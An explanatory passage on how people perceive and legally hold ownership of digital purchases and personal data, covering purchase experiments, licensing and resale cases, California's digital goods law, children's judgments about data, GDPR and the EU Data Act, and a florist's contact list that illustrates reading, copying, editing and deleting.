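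Amazon compared agents such as Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A restaurant can turn away a delivery company, but few restaurants would object if a customer sent her brother to collect her dinner. Whether Muse is more like the delivery company or the brother depends partly on disputed facts. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see anyone's password.

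Amazon also filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California removed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims, and the August ruling left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's servers.

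## Buying from a platform and the feeling of ownership

Someone who has shopped with Amazon or Apple for ten years may have hundreds of films, songs and e-books in her account, and she will probably call them "my films" and "my books". The reader with a favourite library table felt that she owned something she didn't. Someone who buys a film may likewise be sure that she owns it when her contract only lets her watch it, or she may feel that it isn't quite hers even though she paid for it.

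### How people come to feel that a thing is theirs

In the early 2000s, the management researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks set out a theory of psychological ownership to explain why employees come to feel that a job or a company is theirs. They argued that people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it. A guitarist decides who may play her guitar, knows which fret buzzes and has spent years practising on it. All this could also be true of a guitar on long loan from a friend, so she might feel that it is hers, even if she doesn't feel that way about a guitar she inherited last week and has never taken out of its case.

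Digital goods often give buyers less control and fewer ways to get to know them or make them their own. Handling an object makes people feel in control of it, but they can't handle a file. The seller's software may also restrict who can open the file and on which devices. A cook may know her printed cookbook by its stains and the page where it falls open, but her e-book looks much the same after ten years. She can lend the printed book to her sister or display it in the kitchen. An e-book app may let her add notes, but it usually gives her less say over how the book looks and who else can read it.

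But a player who has spent 500 hours building up a game character may have put more of herself into it than into any chair in her house.

### What people will pay for a photograph, a book or a film

Atasoy and Morewedge (2018), in *Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods*, tested whether people value digital things less because they expect to feel less ownership of them. In their first experiment, at the Old North Church in Boston, a research assistant dressed as Paul Revere, a hero of the American Revolution, offered 86 tourists a photograph with him. They could pay any amount, including nothing, and the money went to the foundation that maintains the church. The researchers chose at random whether to take each picture with an instant camera and hand over the print, or with a smartphone and email the file.

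The median payment was $3 for a print and $1 for a file. Tourists in both groups estimated that a photograph cost about $2.90 to produce, and a stranger's holiday picture has no resale value, so neither cost nor resale explains the difference. Everybody paid before seeing the picture, because the print took a few minutes to develop and the email a few minutes to arrive, but people with prints were already holding something, which may be why they paid more. Tourists may also have paid less for files because most could probably have taken a smartphone picture for free, whereas few would have brought an instant camera.

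Atasoy and Morewedge acknowledged that paying for smartphone pictures may seem odd, so they turned to things that people regularly buy. They asked 401 people online for the most they would pay for one of four items: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in print or on Kindle, or the film *The Dark Knight* on DVD or from iTunes. On average, people would pay $9.59 for the printed book and $6.94 for the Kindle version, and $8.98 for the DVD and $5.07 for the download.

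The participants then rated the item on scales from 1 to 7. They expected to enjoy the physical and digital versions about equally. But they expected to feel more ownership of the physical versions (6.04 against 4.69) and thought they were more permanent (5.72 against 4.76).

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, in this case felt ownership or permanence. Averaged over books and films, people would pay $3.34 more for the physical version. Their ratings of felt ownership were 1.35 points higher for it, and each extra point went with about 71 cents more in the price they named, with format and permanence held constant. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that passes through felt ownership:

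1.35 × $0.71 = $0.96

The same method attributed 20 cents to permanence, too little to distinguish from zero, and left the rest unexplained:

$0.96 + $0.20 + $2.18 = $3.34

Felt ownership therefore accounted for about 29% of the gap. That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 cents to $2.08. The analysis also can't show that the feeling caused the price, because participants named their price first. Someone who had just offered $12 for a book may have been more inclined to say that it would feel like theirs.

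### Rentals, *Star Wars* and the need for control

If felt ownership causes part of the gap, the gap should shrink when people don't expect to own the thing. Atasoy and Morewedge asked 275 business students in Boston what they would pay for a textbook for one of their current courses, and told them it would have no resale value. Each student priced one of four options.

| | To buy | To rent for 180 days |
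|---|---|---|
| Printed textbook | $87.81 | $58.97 |
| Kindle textbook | $44.90 | $47.17 |

Buyers would pay about $43 more for the printed book than for the digital one, and renters about $12 more. The $12 difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the true difference was zero. More strikingly, the bottom row shows that students would pay no more to keep a digital textbook than to have it for six months. They offered $29 more to keep the printed one, so they can't have thought that every textbook was useless after the course. The experiment didn't measure felt ownership, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

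If ownership adds value by linking a thing to its owner, whether the thing is physical or digital should matter most when people regard it as part of who they are. Another experiment tested this with 401 people online, who rated how far each of ten film series was part of their "self". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to pay $15.99 for *The Empire Strikes Back*, a *Star Wars* film, on DVD or as a download.

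The average was 2.57 for the DVD and 2.20 for the download. The DVD's advantage was 0.70 points among people who ranked *Star Wars* near the top of the ten series, but only 0.02 among those who ranked it slightly below the middle. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The pattern was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Atasoy and Morewedge scored people's identification with the series in two other ways. Fans may also want the DVD simply because they collect *Star Wars* things.

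The last experiment tested the theory's claim about control. 202 people priced a new book by an author they liked, either printed or digital, and rated statements that measured their need for control, such as "I prefer doing my own planning". People again offered more for the printed book and expected to feel more ownership of it (6.18 against 4.78). The part of the price gap explained by felt ownership was about twice as large for people with a high need for control as for people with a low need.

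Atasoy and Morewedge say this indirect effect is absent in people with a low need for control, but their confidence interval for that group excludes zero, so "weaker" would be more accurate. The experiment also measured participants' general desire for control, not how much control they expected to have over the book. But half the participants rated ownership before naming a price, and the order made no difference, which partly answers the doubt about the experiment with *Harry Potter* and *The Dark Knight*.

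### Resale value, production cost and the contract

Resale value can't explain all these results, since neither the photographs nor the textbook had any. Beliefs about production cost can't explain them all either, because in the last experiment the gap remained after Atasoy and Morewedge adjusted for what each person thought a copy cost to make. It also remained after they adjusted for what people thought the book normally sold for, although people who thought it sold for more offered more.

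The studies controlled less well for differences in the contract. Someone who buys a printed *Harry Potter* can lend it, give it away or leave it to her children, and a Kindle buyer mostly can't. Participants who expected to feel less ownership of the Kindle version may have correctly understood that they would have fewer rights. Telling students that a textbook had no resale value removed only one of these differences.

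The souvenir photographs are the best evidence that the contract isn't the whole explanation, because a tourist with an emailed picture could keep it, copy it and give it away as freely as a print. But Atasoy and Morewedge did not ask the tourists how much ownership they felt. A better test would compare a Kindle book with an e-book file that the buyer can keep, lend and pass on. If people value Kindle books less because of the missing rights, they should value that file nearly as much as a paper book.

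### "Kind of mine, kind of not"

In *Kind of Mine, Kind of Not*, Mardon, Denegri-Knott and Molesworth (2022) argue that digital things disappoint people when they don't behave as physical possessions have led people to expect. The researchers doubt that being digital is itself the problem. They interviewed 25 people in the United Kingdom, aged 17 to 80, between two and five times each. At home, the interviewees showed a researcher the digital things they regarded as "mine".

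Eve, a 35-year-old artist, arranged her vinyl records by occasion, such as dinner parties, and kept the embarrassing ones on the bottom shelf. She wanted to organise the music she had bought from iTunes in the same way, but the software sorted it alphabetically or by genres she disagreed with. She came to think of the music as "kind of mine, kind of not". The researchers examined the software and found that she could have replaced the genres with her own categories. She felt less ownership because she thought she had less control than the software gave her. She later stopped buying digital music and subscribed to Spotify, reasoning that owning downloads added nothing.

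Other interviewees learned that somebody else could change or remove their things. Holly, who was 23, considered all the photographs on her Facebook profile hers, including some of her son that her sister-in-law had uploaded. When the sister-in-law deleted her own profile, those pictures disappeared. Holly began saving copies of pictures to her laptop and phone, and felt more secure about those. David, a teacher, found that Kindle had changed the covers of his e-books and could see no way to stop it. He kept reading them but did not prize them as a collection.

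Andrew, a student, removed the copy protection from his Kindle books so that his girlfriend could read them, and said, "they're really mine now". He had put time and effort into learning how to remove the protection, and doing so gave him control over the books. It gave him no legal rights, however, and removing such protection usually breaks the seller's terms and may break the law.

These interviews are good evidence that people can feel real ownership of digital things, since the feeling changed while the format stayed the same. They can't show how common such experiences are. They also don't contradict the experiments, because physical goods may inspire a stronger feeling of ownership on average even if many people treasure particular digital ones. Eve herself felt her records were more hers than her downloads.

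Companies could probably strengthen the feeling of ownership. Medical Xpress (2024) suggests limiting unnecessary updates, letting readers pass a finished e-book to a friend, and making digital things more visible. Game companies can make digital collectibles scarce by preventing players from copying them. This may make a sword in a game feel more like a physical collectible, but the player still loses it if the company closes the game.

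### What buyers think "Buy Now" gives them

Feeling that you own a digital item does not reliably show what rights the contract gives you. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle (2017), in *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"*, surveyed 1,299 American internet users who had recently paid, or planned to pay, for digital music, books or films. Each person chose a title from an invented online shop called MediaShop and looked at its product page. Of the 970 people who saw a digital item, 14 clicked on the link to the terms of use.

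The page shown to 333 of those people had a "Buy Now" button. The table shows how many of them thought clicking it would give them each right, and what sellers' terms typically provided at the time.

| What the buyer could do | Believed it | Typical position |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item as long as they wanted | 86% | The seller could end access |
| Lend it | Over 40% | Forbidden, with limited exceptions |
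| Give it as a gift | Over 40% | Forbidden |
| Leave it to someone in a will | Nearly 30% | Usually no right to transfer it |
| Resell it | 16% | Forbidden |
| Make copies for other people | 14% | Generally unlawful under copyright law |

About 83% also thought that they would own the item. Since only 16% thought they could resell it, most people evidently meant something less than full ownership. Believing that they could keep the item forever was the best predictor of whether people said they would own it. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle give the example of Linn Nygaard, a Norwegian customer who lost dozens of e-books in 2012 when Amazon erased her Kindle, citing unspecified abuse of its policies. Amazon later restored her account.

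A yes-or-no question can't measure degrees of ownership, which may be why so many people claimed to own a digital purchase even though Atasoy and Morewedge's participants expected to feel only moderate ownership of one. Eve, for example, thought of her iTunes music as only partly hers but also said that she owned it because she had paid for it.

In *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, Manne and Turkewitz (2017) objected that the study does not address what it means to own something. In *Truthiness on the Market*, Perzanowski called their critique "laughably inaccurate" and said the survey measures how well consumers understand the rights they acquire. The objection has some force against the 83% figure, which Perzanowski and Hoofnagle themselves treat as a gauge of people's overall impression. It is much weaker against the figures for lending and resale, because a reader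 can check those answers against the terms.

Some participants saw other versions of the page. A "License Now" button reduced mistaken beliefs, and a short notice listing what buyers could and couldn't do reduced them considerably more. Many participants also said they would pay extra for the missing rights, or would turn to streaming or the file-sharing system BitTorrent if they couldn't get those rights. Nobody spent any money in the shop, so these stated intentions may exaggerate what people would do.

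### Reselling a download

Someone who buys a printed novel can resell it without asking the publisher, because the copyright owner's control over the distribution of a copy ends once that copy is sold. American lawyers call this rule the first sale doctrine, and European lawyers call it exhaustion. Sellers of digital goods usually try to avoid it by granting a licence instead of selling a copy.

In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered database software that Oracle let customers download and use indefinitely for a single fee. Oracle's agreement described the right to use the software as non-transferable, but UsedSoft, a German company, traded in licences that customers no longer needed. The court held that supplying a copy for permanent use at a price reflecting its value was a sale, even if the contract called it a licence. Oracle therefore could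 not prevent resale, although customers who resold the software had to make their own copies unusable.

That decision rested on a European directive about computer programs. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), the same court declined to extend the rule to e-books, which fall under a different directive. The court noted that a used e-book doesn't wear out, so it would compete with new copies more directly than a used paperback does.

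A US federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view of resale in *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018). ReDigi ran an online market for second-hand songs from iTunes. Its software sent a song to ReDigi's server in small pieces, deleting each piece from the seller's computer as it went, so the seller and ReDigi never both had the complete song. The court held that this still created a new copy on the server, which the first sale doctrine doesn't allow because it only lets people dispose of the copy they have.

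Both courts worried that a seller might keep the song or program after selling it. For software, the European court's solution included deleting the seller's copy. ReDigi tried to guarantee deletion but lost because moving the song meant reproducing it, so the case didn't depend on whether Apple had sold or licensed the song. Even a person who owns her copy of a download may have no practical way to sell it without also selling the device it's stored on.

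### California restricts the word "buy"

Legislators can also require sellers to describe purchases more accurately. A 2016 paper from a task force at the US Department of Commerce recommended telling people whether they were paying for "access to content or ownership of a copy" (Morrison Foerster, *A New California Digital Content Law Establishes New Requirements for Advertisers*). California addressed the problem with AB 2426, which its governor signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025 (Sidley, *California's New Digital Goods Law AB 2426*, 2024). The law covers apps, games, music, films and e-books (Morgan Lewis, *California Becomes First State to Pass Law Targeting Advertising of Digital Media*, 2024).

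Under California's digital goods disclosure law, a seller who can revoke access must disclose that the customer is getting a licence if it uses "buy", "purchase" or similar words. It can either give a clear notice with easy access to the terms (Baker McKenzie's *Do You Sell Digital Goods to Consumers*) or have the customer acknowledge the licence, a full list of its restrictions and, where relevant, the seller's power to withdraw access (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Actions Under California’s Digital Goods Disclosure Law Reach Video Games*). Permanent downloads that the seller can't delete remotely are exempt, but Revision Legal points out that most purchases on platforms don't qualify.

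The MediaShop survey suggests that the choice between these options matters. A notice that mentions a licence and links to the terms resembles the "License Now" button, and hardly anyone clicked on the terms. A list of restrictions is closer to the short notice, which worked better. Neither option gives the customer more rights, because the law regulates advertising and disclosure. A seller that complies can still take a film away.

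Customers have begun to sue under the law. In *Reingold v. Amazon.com Services LLC* (2025), the plaintiff alleges that Amazon offers films to "buy" on Prime Video without giving customers the full rights that the word implies. According to *Amazon Prime Video Lawsuit Claims Customers Who ‘Buy’ Content Are Misled*, the plaintiff also alleges that Amazon never plainly tells customers they are getting only a revocable licence.

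In January 2026, another customer sued the retailer GameStop over a digital copy of the game *Elden Ring Nightreign*. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, his claim relies on indirect language throughout the purchase process rather than a "buy" or "purchase" button at checkout. If a court accepts that argument, removing one word from a button won't be enough to comply with the law. *Selling Digital Goods in California* (Collins, 2026) describes law firms as only beginning to bring such cases a year after the law took effect.

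### Two mistakes about purchases

A digital thing can have an owner even if nobody seems to value it much, though a person or a machine that learned about ownership from what people say and pay could conclude otherwise. Some of the tourists in Boston paid nothing for their photographs, but the photographs were still theirs. A company's folder of scanned receipts may have no resale or sentimental value, yet the company may need it for a tax inspection. Low prices may help to explain why people condemn digital theft less than physical theft, but they don't mean that a file has no owner or that losing it would be trivial. Holly had paid nothing for the pictures of her son, but she was shocked when they disappeared.

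The opposite mistake is to treat a receipt as proof of full ownership. Suppose Hannah asks an AI agent to sell everything she owns and no longer uses. It finds orders for a DVD player, some DVDs, and films she "bought" on a streaming platform. She can sell the player and the discs, but she probably has only a licence to the streamed films, which she can't transfer. The studios or other rights holders have the copyright, and the platform controls the copies on its servers. Selling her login instead would probably break the platform's terms.

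Hannah's licence still gives her a better claim to watch the films than a stranger has. If her flatmate removed them from her library, the fact that she never owned them wouldn't excuse him.

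## Personal data: information about someone

The platform that streams Hannah's films probably also records which ones she watches and where she stops. She didn't write those records, doesn't store them and never paid for them. She may still call them "my data", because they are about her.

With ordinary objects, being the person described or depicted is a weak cue to ownership. A biography of a footballer belongs to whoever bought the copy, and a portrait may belong to someone the sitter never met. With personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, it is often the only cue that suggests that person is the owner.

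Information can be about one person even if someone else recorded, bought or stored it. New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product—But Do You Own the Data?* (2025) gives the example of Jessie, who tracks her runs with a fitness app. The company behind the app analyses her heart rate and routes and sells them to advertisers. If Jessie borrowed her brother's running watch, the recordings might go to his account, but they would still be about her.

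### Sally and the computer game

*Data ownership judgments in childhood* (Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori, 2026) tested whether children use this cue. In Study 1, an experimenter told 90 children aged five to ten about Sally, who tells a computer game six things. Three are about her: she lives in a house on Kirk Street, she goes to Smithson School and she is a girl. The others are general: houses have kitchens, kids go to school and some girls like rainbows. After each one, the experimenter said that the game now had the information and asked whether it belonged to Sally, the game or no one.

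Children aged seven and a half or older named Sally significantly more often for the personal facts than for the general ones. Younger children did too, but the difference was not significant.

In Study 2, a different group of 128 children, aged five to twelve, said who should be "in charge of" the information. They first heard that the person in charge decides who gets to use it and who gets told. Children aged five to seven chose Sally about equally often for both kinds of fact. Eight- and nine-year-olds chose her more often for the personal facts, and the difference was larger among children aged ten to twelve.

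Nancekivell and colleagues take the similar ages in the two studies as support for the naive theory of ownership. If children have a coherent theory, they should start to think the owner is in charge of information at about the age when they start to see it as owned. The ages match only approximately, because no child answered both questions and each age group spans two years or more. Another possible explanation is that children learn at about eight to tell facts about Sally from facts about the world, and then link her more closely to the facts about her, whichever question they are asked.

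The children's full answers appear in Nancekivell and Fahey's *Who Owns Your Information?* (2022). It used the same story, question and target of 108 children as Study 1, and had tested 87 of them, so it is probably an interim report on that study rather than independent evidence. The column for Sally in this table is the remainder after subtracting the other answers.

| Age and type of fact | Sally | The game | No one | Both |
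|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8, personal | 59% | 22% | 17% | 2% |
| Under 8, general | 54% | 28% | 17% | 1% |
| Over 8, personal | 53% | 34% | 9% | 4% |
| Over 8, general | 21% | 39% | 33% | 7% |

The older children were no more likely than the younger ones to say that Sally's address belonged to her, but far fewer of them said that the fact that houses have kitchens did. So by about eight, children distinguish personal from general information, but these figures don't show that this is when they discover that a person owns facts about herself.

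About a third of the older children said that the game owned Sally's personal information. Nancekivell and colleagues suggest that some children think people can transfer such information, while others think a person can't give it away, like a part of her body. Some may also have taken "belongs to" to mean "is with", because the question came straight after a reminder that the game had the information. That would help explain why 39% of the older children said that a fact about kitchens belonged to the game.

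The younger children may have named Sally so often because, in the story, she has every piece of information before the game does. A child who treats the first possessor as the owner would give her all six pieces. Or they may have named her because she is the main character. A story in which the game learns Sally's address before she does, perhaps because her family is about to move, could separate the effect of having information first from the effect of being the person it is about.

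Older children also seemed to treat the fact that Sally is a girl differently from her address and school. Nancekivell and Fahey suggest that a fact other people can usually see may feel harder to own, because nobody can control who knows it.

### Tracking other people's belongings

Information can also be about a person indirectly. The location of a backpack, for example, usually reveals where its owner is. Gelman, Davidson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing Digital Privacy*, asked 329 children aged four to ten and adults whether it was acceptable for someone to use a mobile GPS device to track their own possession or someone else's.

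Young children and adults both found tracking more acceptable when the tracker was the owner. But young children approved of tracking another person's things, while adults disapproved. The children even judged someone who attached a tracking device and didn't use it more negatively than someone who attached it to track the object, perhaps because they were thinking of how a tracker can help find a lost bag. So a child can know whose backpack it is without realizing that its location might be private.

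Gelman, Cuneo and colleagues later asked 416 Americans, from five-year-olds to adults, to judge people who accessed someone else's digital information (*The Roles of Privacy and Trust in Children's Evaluations and Explanations*, 2021). Nancekivell and colleagues cite this study for the finding that children are more accepting when the people tracked belong to the tracker's own group. Ownership alone can't explain that difference, since a backpack belongs to its owner whether the owner is a friend or a stranger.

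### When adults feel that data are theirs

Adults' sense that they own their data is less steady than the phrase "my data" implies. The World Economic Forum's *You don't care enough about your data. This is why* (2018) argues that people find it hard to feel that they own their data because they have little control over it, don't know it intimately and have invested little in it. Pierce and his colleagues identified control, intimate knowledge and investment as the three sources of psychological ownership in workplaces. People also can't feel it when a company collects their data.

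Amoyaw, Szilagyi and Nancekivell, in *Data Ownership and Privacy*, tested how an obvious loss of control affects people's views of their data. They asked 51 psychology students to imagine a shopping app that stored their device type, the product videos they had watched and the name of their Wi-Fi network. The students rated, on 10-point scales, how much they felt they owned each kind of data, how important it was to keep it private and how helpful it was to them. They then read that police with a warrant were searching the app, and gave the same ratings again.

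Privacy ratings rose by 0.62 points on average and ownership ratings by 0.28, while helpfulness ratings hardly changed. Students whose privacy ratings rose more also tended to have larger rises in their ownership ratings (a correlation of 0.40). The rise in ownership was small and only just significant, and the results were preliminary. Young Minds Research's *SONA Studies* gives a later total of 90 participants. If the effect is real, people can feel more like owners as they lose control, even though a warrant doesn't change who owns anything.

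Felt ownership also seems to affect what people share. Cichy, Salge and Kohli's *Extending the Privacy Calculus* (2014) reports three studies of data from connected devices, in which people who felt more ownership of their data were less willing to disclose them because they worried more about privacy. Later research on car drivers, including a field experiment with 324 of them, suggests that worry is only part of the explanation, because drivers who felt that their driving data were theirs could be reluctant to share even harmless data that raised no privacy concerns.

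In cars, people don't always feel that they own the data about themselves. According to *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (2026), car owners often felt that they owned more than the data about their own driving. People who drove someone else's car felt much less ownership, even though the sensors were collecting their personal data, and many thought the car owner ultimately controlled the data. They seem to have judged ownership by who owned the thing that produced the data, as people do with apples from a neighbour's tree. Being the subject of data is therefore a cue to ownership that other cues can outweigh, even in the subject's own judgment.

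### Should people own their personal data?

Some people argue that the law should make the feeling a fact. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Information about a person is tied to her more closely than to anyone else, because it describes her life and her activities usually produce it.
2. Someone with such a tie to a thing should decide who uses it.
3. Companies make money from personal data, so the person should also be able to sell the data or refuse to.
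4. Someone who may use a thing, keep others from using it and sell it is its owner.

If all this is right, people should own their personal data. Many already have similar intuitions. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, for instance, raises the possibility that people consider it unethical for anyone else to make money from images of their face.

One fact can be tied to several people, which is a problem for the claim about close ties. The route of Jessie's Sunday run also shows where her running partner was, and her DNA test reveals something about her brother. Joint ownership is harder to apply to such facts than to a couple's house, because a couple usually chose to buy the house together and two people can discuss a sale. If everyone in a wedding photograph had to agree before anyone used it, one distant cousin could block the album. Letting each guest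 sell the picture alone would leave the others with little control over it, even though they owned it too.

Selling personal data also differs from selling a car because the buyer can't fully return the data. Suppose Jessie sells her medical history to a research company and regrets it. The company can delete its copy, but an employee who has read it can't forget it on request. Companies face the same problem with secret recipes, yet they still trade them under contracts. Property rights would add some protection, since Jessie could enforce them against a stranger who never signed the contract, though she would first have to find out that the stranger had her data.

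A sale can also harm people who took no part in it. If most careful drivers sold their driving records to insurers, an insurer might assume that anyone who refused was careless and charge them more. King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025) reports an experiment by Leonie Gerhards, Tim Friehe and Franziska Weber, in which people were less willing to sell their data if the sale could compromise somebody else's privacy. Harm to others counts against an unrestricted right to sell personal data, which is the main thing that ownership would add. It does not rule out ownership altogether, since people can own land even though they may not use it to poison a river.

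The argument also overlooks that a right to decide how something is used doesn't always include a right to sell it. People can decide whether to donate a kidney, but almost every country forbids them to sell one. Someone could likewise accept that people should control how their data is used and still deny that the data should be for sale.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a rival account, contextual integrity, which doesn't depend on anyone owning the data. On this account, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. To judge a flow, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms the sender passes it on.

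Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much. The doctor may tell a liver specialist who is treating her, because patients expect doctors to share what treatment requires. If he tells her employer, he breaks the norms of medicine, even though he is sharing the same information. We can tell these two cases apart without deciding whether the patient or the doctor owns the fact.

The account works well for facts about several people. Wedding guests normally send their photographs to the couple but don't sell them to advertising agencies, and we can judge either act by these norms without deciding how many people own the photograph.

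It is less helpful where norms are missing or bad. A new kind of app may have no settled norms, and in a firm where managers have always read private messages, that norm may be the problem. In such cases Nissenbaum asks whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting and wider moral and political values. People who disagree about what a workplace is for will then also disagree about whether managers should read the messages.

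Amoyaw and colleagues suggest combining the two views, so that features of the setting affect people's judgments by changing how much control they think they have. Their police search can't test this, since it both gave the data to an unexpected recipient and reduced people's control. A variation on Sally's story might test it better. The game could use her address to post her a prize in one version and sell it to a toy company in the other, with Sally agreeing to both uses. If only her permission matters, people should accept both equally.

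### What the law gives instead

The European Union gives people rights over their personal data without making them owners. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It generally doesn't matter who recorded the information or whose computer it is on. The person it concerns has several rights, each with exceptions:

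- She can find out whether an organisation is using her data and get a copy.
- She can have mistakes corrected.
- She can have data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs them.
- She can object to some uses, and can always stop the use of her data for direct marketing.
- She can take data that she provided to another service, if the organisation processes them by computer on the basis of her consent or a contract.

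These rights are weaker than ownership in that an organisation can use personal data without consent when the use is necessary for a contract, a legal duty or certain other purposes. For example, an employer can use a worker's bank details to pay her without asking her to agree. The rights are stronger than ownership in that someone who consents can withdraw her consent at any time, while someone who has sold a bicycle can't normally demand it back. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including wider grounds for refusing access requests that abuse the right.

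The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to data based on who uses a product rather than whom the data is about. It covers connected products, such as cars and washing machines that collect data about their use. A "user" is someone who owns such a product or has a contractual right to use it temporarily, such as a person renting a car. Users can get the data their use generates free of charge and have it sent to someone else, such as an independent garage. Products put on the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible to the user where relevant and technically feasible.

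The Data Act and the GDPR can both apply to one journey, because some of the many kinds of data a car produces can qualify as personal, as EY's *GDPR application in the context of car connectivity* (2022) discusses. Suppose Aisha lends her car to Paul for a weekend as a favour. She is the user under the Data Act, so she can ask the manufacturer for the car's data. But data about Paul's trips is information about Paul, and the manufacturer needs a valid legal basis under the GDPR before it can give her that data. Paul probably isn't a user under the Data Act, but he can ask for his own personal data under the GDPR if he can show which trips were his.

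The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so what Jessie can do about her fitness data depends largely on where she lives. In California, she could tell a business covered by the state's privacy law to delete data it had collected from her and to stop selling it. She wouldn't have to prove that the data was her property.

### A florist's contact list

Marta, a self-employed florist in Lisbon, has spent eight years compiling a contact list of 400 customers and suppliers. It contains names, telephone numbers and notes such as "allergic to lilies", and a cloud company stores it. Marta could claim to own the list because she created it, the cloud company could claim it because it possesses it, and each customer or supplier could claim the entry about them.

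Marta has the best claim to the list as a collection. If she made a substantial investment in gathering or checking its contents, EU law may also give her a database right, which would let her stop a rival florist from copying the whole list. The right wouldn't stop the rival from having a number that a customer gave him.

The cloud company holds the list for Marta and, under the GDPR, may normally use it only on her instructions. If it sent advertisements to her customers, having the numbers on its servers would not be a defence.

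Marta's own claim has limits too. She can ring a customer, Tomás, about the flowers he ordered, because he gave her his number for that. If a photographer asks for the number, she should check with Tomás first. She also shouldn't let a new messaging app upload the list to look for people she knows, since that would give the app's company 400 numbers that aren't only hers to share. If she kept a list purely for friends and family, the GDPR wouldn't apply to her, but a friend might still be annoyed if she passed on his number.

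Tomás can ask Marta for a copy of what she has recorded about him, and in some circumstances can have it erased, but he has no right to see the rest of the list. One note reads "Inês, white roses for her wedding to Tomás, June 2021". The couple have since divorced, and he wants the note removed, while Inês wants to order the same roses again. Ownership doesn't settle the disagreement, because the note is about both of them. Marta could delete Tomás's name and keep the record of which flowers Inês ordered.

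## Taking without loss: reading, copying, changing and deleting

If a rival florist secretly copied Marta's contact list, Marta would still have all 400 entries. She could ring the same customers the next morning and might never learn of the copying. She would have good reason to complain if she found out, but it is harder to say what the rival had taken from her.

### The separate rights of an owner

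In a 1961 essay, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven standard features of ownership. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, decide how others use it, earn income from it, and sell or destroy it. They also include burdens, such as the risk of losing it to pay a debt. Honoré didn't think a person needs all eleven to count as an owner. Most of what can go wrong with a file involves five rights: to use it, exclude others from it, transfer it, earn from it and destroy it.

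The rival florist has violated Marta's right to exclude him, but he hasn't stopped her from using the list, selling it with her business or deleting it. Whether he affects her right to earn from it depends on whether he contacts her customers. If he offers them all a discount, she may lose some of them.

The same question arose on a larger scale when prosecutors accused the activist Aaron Swartz of downloading more than four million academic articles from the online library JSTOR. The prosecutor said that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". *In Defense of Specialized Theft Statutes* (Gray and Jones, 2013) disagrees, partly because JSTOR still had all its articles. It argues that the library's property would have lost very little value if Swartz had only kept his copies, but a great deal if he had given them away on a website. Swartz handed the files over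 to JSTOR, which took no legal action. He died in 2013, before the criminal case came to trial.

The table shows how the five rights apply to seven things someone might do to Marta's list without her permission. In each case, she has no other copy.

| Act | Rights it affects | Does Marta lose the list? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Exclude | No | No, because the reader can't unlearn the contents |
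| Copy | Exclude, and perhaps earn | No | Only by deleting every copy |
| Share | Exclude, and often earn | No | Rarely, once other people have it |
| Edit | Use | She loses whatever the edit replaced | Yes, if the software saved the earlier version |
| Move | Use | Not if she can find it | Usually, if someone knows where it was |
| Delete | All five | Yes | Only if the system kept a recoverable version |
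| Lock out | Use, transfer, earn and destroy | Yes, for as long as it lasts | Yes, if someone who controls the account restores her access |

How much an owner loses is separate from how easily anyone can undo the act. Someone who changes Marta's password locks her out of the whole list but can restore her access in a minute, while reading the list takes nothing from her and can't be undone.

Deleting Marta's list affects even her right to destroy it, because that decision was hers. Even if she planned to delete the list when she retired, that wouldn't entitle anyone else to do it for her.

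### What "do not take" leaves out

Children learn early that they shouldn't take other people's things. For a toy, this rule covers most serious wrongs, since taking the toy also stops its owner from playing with it. A child or a machine that learned the rule from toys and bicycles might check only whether the owner still has her property. It would then miss a stranger reading her files, because she still has them afterward.

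In the English case *Oxford v Moss*, a student obtained an exam paper before the exam, read it and returned it. The court held that he had not stolen the confidential information in it. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a later case about money in a video game, the Court of Appeal explained that knowledge can't be stolen because a person who passes it to someone else still has it. But the student still wronged the university. Exam questions are useful only while candidates don't know them, so reading the paper made it as useless as burning it would have.

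The damage from most unwanted reading is less obvious. If Joel reads Nadia's notes on doubtful refunds, the notes are as useful to her as before, but he now knows something she had chosen not to tell him. Young children may not object to this kind of intrusion, since the children Gelman and colleagues studied approved of tracking other people's belongings.

Overwriting is also easy to miss, in this case because something is still there afterwards. Suppose Marta's new assistant sorts the names in her contact list alphabetically, but not the columns beside them. The file still has the same name, the same owner and the same 400 names and numbers. He has taken nothing, but every customer is now listed with somebody else's telephone number and allergies. Marta can undo the sorting if she notices at once, but after a month of corrections and new customers, she may have to choose between restoring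 an old version and keeping her recent work.

Moving a file can do similar harm. The assistant might put the list in a tidier folder, where the program that prints Marta's delivery labels can't find it.

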